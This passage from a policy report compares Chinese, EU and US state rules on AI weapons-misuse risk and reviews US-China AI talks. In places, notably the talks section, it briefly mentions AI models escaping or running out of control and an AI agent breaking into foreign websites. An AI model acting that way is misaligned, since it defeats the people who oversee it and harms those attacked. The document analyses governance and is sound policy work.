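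At the end of that month Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each will also have an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. The accord doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It isn't a law, and it doesn't establish a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

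In early December the White House announced that the companies would set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If those standards include a test for biological and chemical weapons, the accord could become more specific than the state laws, though it would still carry no penalty. Congress could go further. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal law from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, refers to catastrophic risks. A federal law could also weaken the existing rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

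### The duties side by side

The table compares only binding rules, so it leaves out TC260's Framework, the Commitments and the White House accord. Its EU entries assume the developer has signed the Code.

| | China | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the Commission adds | A model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
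| Where weapons appear | Not in the 31 risks that the filing tests cover | Preamble of the Act; list of four risks in the Code | Definition of catastrophic risk | Definition of catastrophic risk | Definition of catastrophic risk |
| Is weapons testing required? | No | Yes | An assessment, by a method the developer chooses | As in California | As in California |
| Approval before release | Yes | No | No | No, but large developers must register | No, but large developers must register |
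| Who sees the results | Regulators | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary, and an auditor |
| Maximum penalty | Suspension of the service, or no launch | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The usual contrast between China inspecting models and the West making developers keep their own promises fits American state laws well but European law less well. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies contain, so a developer could follow a weak policy fully and still break the law. The Commission can also test a model and take it off the market.

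The Chinese authorities also do less themselves than the contrast suggests, since the provider usually runs the filing tests, much as a Western developer would. They differ from their Western counterparts mainly in that they can refuse permission.

New York's register resembles Chinese filing in that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current entry. But the entry gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, with no information about the model. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

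The laws also differ on the earlier example of a developer whose tests show that its chatbot brings novices much closer to a known biological weapon. In China, the developer would have no clear duty to mention the finding. A signatory of the EU's Code would have to add safeguards until it judged the risk acceptable, and then report the finding to the AI Office. A large developer in California would have more freedom to launch, because it would have to do only what its own policy requires. It would also have to publish a summary of the result by launch day, so the public would learn more than in Europe.

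The penalties differ just as much. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent in the American states. For a Chinese company, losing approval at home would usually cost far more than any of these fines. China therefore has the strongest penalty, but its rules don't clearly tie that penalty to weapons. If the filing tests had a separate pass mark for weapons, China would have a mandatory check before release that none of the Western laws provides.

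European and American law deal better with open-weight models than China's rules do. China doesn't seem to require a filing when a developer publishes a model's weights. Under the American state laws, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for "modification" and "copying", which plainly covers offering it for download. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

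Western laws, like China's filing rules, mostly do not cover specialised biological design tools. The American state laws regulate only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the EU's strictest duties also apply only to general-purpose models. All the size limits create a similar gap, since a smaller model could be unusually good at biology. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

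### Do these laws apply to Chinese developers?

A Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties there as a European one. The Act and the Code cover providers wherever they are based, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer from outside the EU whose model has systemic risk must also appoint a representative there, even if it gives the weights away. New York's law covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a developer to American companies.

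Whether the EU and American state laws cover a Chinese model depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'. Later Chinese models have probably used considerably more, and some may well exceed the EU's threshold, but developers don't always publish enough information for outsiders to calculate the total.

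The revenue test exempts more companies from the main duties in the American states. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance earn far more than $500 million a year, but start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax probably earned much less in 2025. These start-ups could therefore release a very capable model in California without publishing a frontier policy or the results of any weapons tests.

Companies can also try to stay out of a market. Tencent's licences for several of its open-weight Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Such terms would help Tencent argue that it hasn't offered the models in Europe, though they wouldn't stop Europeans from downloading the files. Tencent may have had other reasons for the exclusion, such as privacy law.

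There seems to be no public case against a Chinese developer under the AI Act or the three state laws. The best-known European action against one was over privacy, when Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. An American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The European Commission has more leverage because it can also restrict access to the European market, but this matters little to a developer that gives away its model weights and earns its money in China.

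## How high does this risk rank for the Chinese state?

The Chinese state probably ranks the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction below forbidden political content, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Its binding AI rules deal mainly with content, and press reports of its leaders' speeches in 2026 are mostly about human control and attacks on infrastructure. But the government has warned other countries since 2023 that terrorists could misuse AI, and some Chinese scholars want limits on models that contain too much knowledge about weapons. The public evidence doesn't show whether the government's warnings reflect real worry, mainly serve diplomacy, or do some of both.

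### What leaders and diplomats have said

The warning about terrorists comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that the government addressed to other countries in October 2023. The government asks countries to join in preventing and combating the abuse and malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not the premier of the same name), quotes the passage in the Tsinghua collection by 鲁 and colleagues. The passage doesn't specify a weapon, so it covers using AI to make a recruitment video as well as a nerve agent.

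In the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the government proposed sharing information about threats. Li connects this with standards the Chinese AI industry is developing for sharing intelligence on attacks against AI systems, such as data poisoning and model theft. Such exchanges would help a company defend against hackers, but they wouldn't alert anyone to a user trying to make a pathogen.

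Xi Jinping has put more emphasis on human control. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times, he told the World AI Conference that the authorities should pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". "Derivative" risks probably include the harm people do with AI, so the term could cover its use for weapons.

At the UN in August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said China was speeding up research on broader AI laws. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. That warning concerns how states use AI, which is a separate problem from terrorists asking a chatbot for help.

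The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned about hacking in an article of 13 September. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer networks China depends on most. His priorities partly reflect his ministry's job of dealing with foreign spies. The press accounts of all these statements are also much shorter than the originals, and a reporter writing about runaway AI could easily have left out a line on weapons.

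### The case that the concern is real

Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 weapons passage "perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government" that modern AI models inevitably learn dual-use knowledge during training. They also report that TC260 repeated its advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. In an expert commentary on the 2025 edition, Beijing Institute of Technology professor Hong Yanqing counted its discussion of extreme risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, among the most important changes.

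Some of the Tsinghua scholars go well beyond TC260. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the centre that published the collection, thinks developers could openly release general reasoning and programming abilities, but should restrict models with proven CBRN-related abilities. She writes that before publishing a model's weights, a company should test how non-experts could misuse it and bring in outside specialists, for instance in biosecurity. The company could also delay publication until safety research has matured.

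Two of her co-authors in the same collection also want firmer rules for open models. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University proposes a treaty that would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models, drawing on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks states should first get their own open-source developers to monitor the models they have already released.

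These proposals would burden Chinese companies, because many of them publish their model weights. If the scholars had only wanted to reassure foreigners, they could have been much vaguer. Their centre does commissioned research for the foreign ministry and the science ministry, so officials have probably heard these arguments, though they may not accept them.

Xiao's evidence on CBRN comes from abroad, which weakens her case. She relies on the International AI Safety Report, on tests that OpenAI ran with academic experts, and on a RAND report in which three American models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recreating a live virus. She cites no test by a Chinese laboratory. Chinese officials may therefore have picked up this concern largely from Western research. Their concern could still be sincere, but results from Chinese models would give them a stronger reason to act.

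### The case that other risks come first

Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect that to change. They also point out that the 2025 Framework covers nearly thirty risks, so inclusion guarantees little. China requires a test with a pass mark for forbidden content, but not for weapons knowledge.

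The 2026 edition suggests that hacking and runaway agents have also moved ahead of WMD misuse, since TC260 gave cyberattack its own section and added an appendix on agents. The space a document gives a topic is only a rough guide to its importance, but this inference fits what Chen and Xi emphasised that summer.

This order makes sense for a government that deals first with the harms already happening. Xiao describes a broad international consensus that disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, while CBRN misuse is unlikely but would have extremely severe consequences. Sun finds that terrorist groups still use language models in a scattered, experimental way, mostly for propaganda, recruitment and planning. For example, after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced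 the attack.

But the expected harm also depends on how many people an attack would kill. An attack with a one in a thousand chance of happening each year that would kill a million people has the same expected toll as a danger that kills a thousand people every year. Testing a model for weapons capabilities before its release would also cost little compared with training it. So even if Chinese officials consider such an attack very unlikely, that doesn't explain why they haven't required a test.

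Li's account of Chinese practice gives the best picture of where the effort goes. He describes a system of government supervision, company responsibility, industry self-discipline and public oversight, all aimed at misuse by non-state actors. His examples come from everyday regulation:

- Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, stages mock attacks to improve its model's ability to recognise false information.
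- Xiaohongshu, a social media company, trains its model on specialist data so that it handles questions about medicine, finance and children better.
- The public can report privacy violations, threats to data security and online abuse to the authorities.

None of this would stop someone from getting help with a weapon. The mismatch comes partly from Li's definition of non-state actors, which includes companies, universities and charities as well as terrorists. He lists the Biosecurity Law among the relevant laws and says developers should set red lines and restrict the deployment of higher-risk models, but he doesn't name a test for weapons knowledge or a body to run one.

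Brian Tse of Concordia AI has said that China and the United States frame and prioritise AI risks differently. Xiao describes one such disagreement, over whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people involved or by its effect on the whole system. A regulator who judges by intentions will look for suspicious users, while one who judges by systemic effects will worry as soon as a dangerous ability becomes widely available, even if nobody has tried to misuse it. The second regulator will therefore be much more concerned about open-weight models.

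Xiao connects this disagreement with the terms "AI safety" and "AI security". She complains that Britain and the United States have moved towards "security", and that this makes it easier to treat AI as a contest between rivals and harder to cooperate. Her complaint has some merit, but China's minister of state security presents American models in much the same way.

### The case that the language is mainly diplomatic

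TC260 may also have written its weapons passages mainly for foreign readers. This is an inference, and Sheehan and Singer are inclined to disagree with it, though they provide some of the best evidence for it. TC260 stated in the 2025 edition that it had created the first edition to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. It published official English translations of both editions.

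The changes in wording support the same conclusion. The 2025 text replaces "non-experts" with extremists and terrorists, the same culprits the Initiative names. The new phrases about control regimes and peace in all regions are diplomatic language, of little practical use to an engineer who has to filter training data.

Weapons misuse is also a convenient subject for talks between rivals. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher who contributed to the Tsinghua collection, argues that both countries fear it, that it is fairly technical and free of ideology, and that an agreement wouldn't require either side to hold back its AI industry. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that the two countries start by adopting matching basic safeguards, such as guardrails on what models produce about chemistry and biology. Both essays first appeared on the website of the Brookings Institution, an American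 think tank, so the authors clearly had foreign readers in mind.

China also gives up almost nothing by including a warning in a non-binding document. Its diplomats can use the warning to show that their country takes catastrophic risks seriously, while Chinese companies carry on as before.

Sheehan and Singer, however, conclude that the Framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and that abroad it serves as an example rather than the basis for a particular agreement. They note that CAC released the second edition during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different project about spreading the use of AI. The first edition had also led to domestic standards.

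The third edition came out a week before AI talks with the United States, but TC260 had also published the previous two in September, so the date doesn't need a diplomatic explanation. The stronger evidence against a diplomatic motive is that public accounts of the talks give little sign that China's negotiators made weapons a prominent subject. They should have done so if China had written about weapons mainly to impress foreigners.

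### The talks with the United States

The Chinese and American governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng writes that the talks stalled because of policy disagreements and the change of American administration. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement covered the two countries' own arsenals and did not address people who might use AI to obtain a weapon.

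At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to resume talks on AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The new talks began in September as part of trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid, in-depth and constructive. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks. Both are economic officials, so weapons experts may have had little say over the agenda.

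Xi then visited the White House. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the meeting. The Chinese side said the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which is broad enough to include weapons. The American side announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Both this article and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) report that the dialogue would meet by November.

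The clearest preview of that meeting came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out three likely subjects:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't;
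- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and bring in more countries.

Weapons misuse isn't on the list, although it could come up when the negotiators define a major risk. Yuyuan Tantian is referring to incidents in which models escape or run out of control.

American experts mostly expect the incident channel to deal with similar events. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, and Kyle Chan of Brookings describes an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks using AI, which would presumably cover an attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help.

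By then, though, a warning would be too late to prevent the attack. It would be more useful for one country to tell the other when tests show that a downloadable model can help someone make a pathogen. Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Neither TC260's advice on incidents nor the American state laws clearly cover a worrying test result.

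Bessent has described an aim that would better suit work on weapons risks. In November he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Tests of chemical and biological knowledge would be an obvious choice, since American developers already run them and Shanghai AI Lab has published its own. But neither country would want to share the most sensitive questions, because good test questions show what an attacker needs to know.

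Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention weapons misuse. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

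Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Even if both armies keep to the agreement, it won't affect whether terrorists can get help from a chatbot.

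The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The previews and official statements all date from before that round, so they are evidence only of what the negotiators planned to discuss. Any result would be hard to enforce, since War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures without any means of verification.

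Unofficial talks have gone further. R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on seven years of meetings between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security, and discusses a shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Experts from both countries have therefore been discussing biological misuse for some time, and their governments could build on those discussions.

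### What evidence would settle the question

New rules, funding and enforcement would show more about China's priorities than further warnings would. The table lists the evidence we would expect to see if each explanation were right. These entries are inferences, and more than one explanation could be partly right.

| | The concern is real | Other risks come first | The language is mainly diplomatic |
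|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | A separate pass mark for weapons questions | Stricter tests for content, hacking and agents only | No new tests, but more warnings in English |
| Money and staff | A state-funded programme to test models' chemical and biological knowledge | Spending on cyber defence and content monitoring | Spending on conferences and exchanges |
| Enforcement | Action against a company whose model helped with a weapon | Campaigns against false or harmful content | None at home |
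| Talks with the United States | An exchange of methods for testing weapons knowledge | Agreements on runaway agents and cyberattacks | A joint statement on weapons with no follow-up |

So far the public evidence mostly fits the middle column. The filing tests cover content, the campaigns against AI misuse have had other targets, and the talks with the United States have mainly concerned incidents and human control. A required test for weapons misuse would be the most informative change, because it would place a burden on Chinese developers that a warning doesn't.

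The security services or the army may already be secretly testing Chinese models for weapons knowledge. This is most plausible for nuclear weapons, because private developers can't properly test for nuclear knowledge without access to secrets. The lack of a public test for nuclear knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the state is indifferent to the risk. The lack of a required test for chemical or biological knowledge is stronger evidence, since university and company laboratories can do much of that work openly.

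Secret tests might still leave traces if they affected what developers release. A developer might delay a model without explanation, remove an ability between versions or suddenly stop publishing its weights. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights could be such a trace if regulators privately asked for it, but if the company acted alone, the policy is evidence of DeepSeek's priorities, not the state's.
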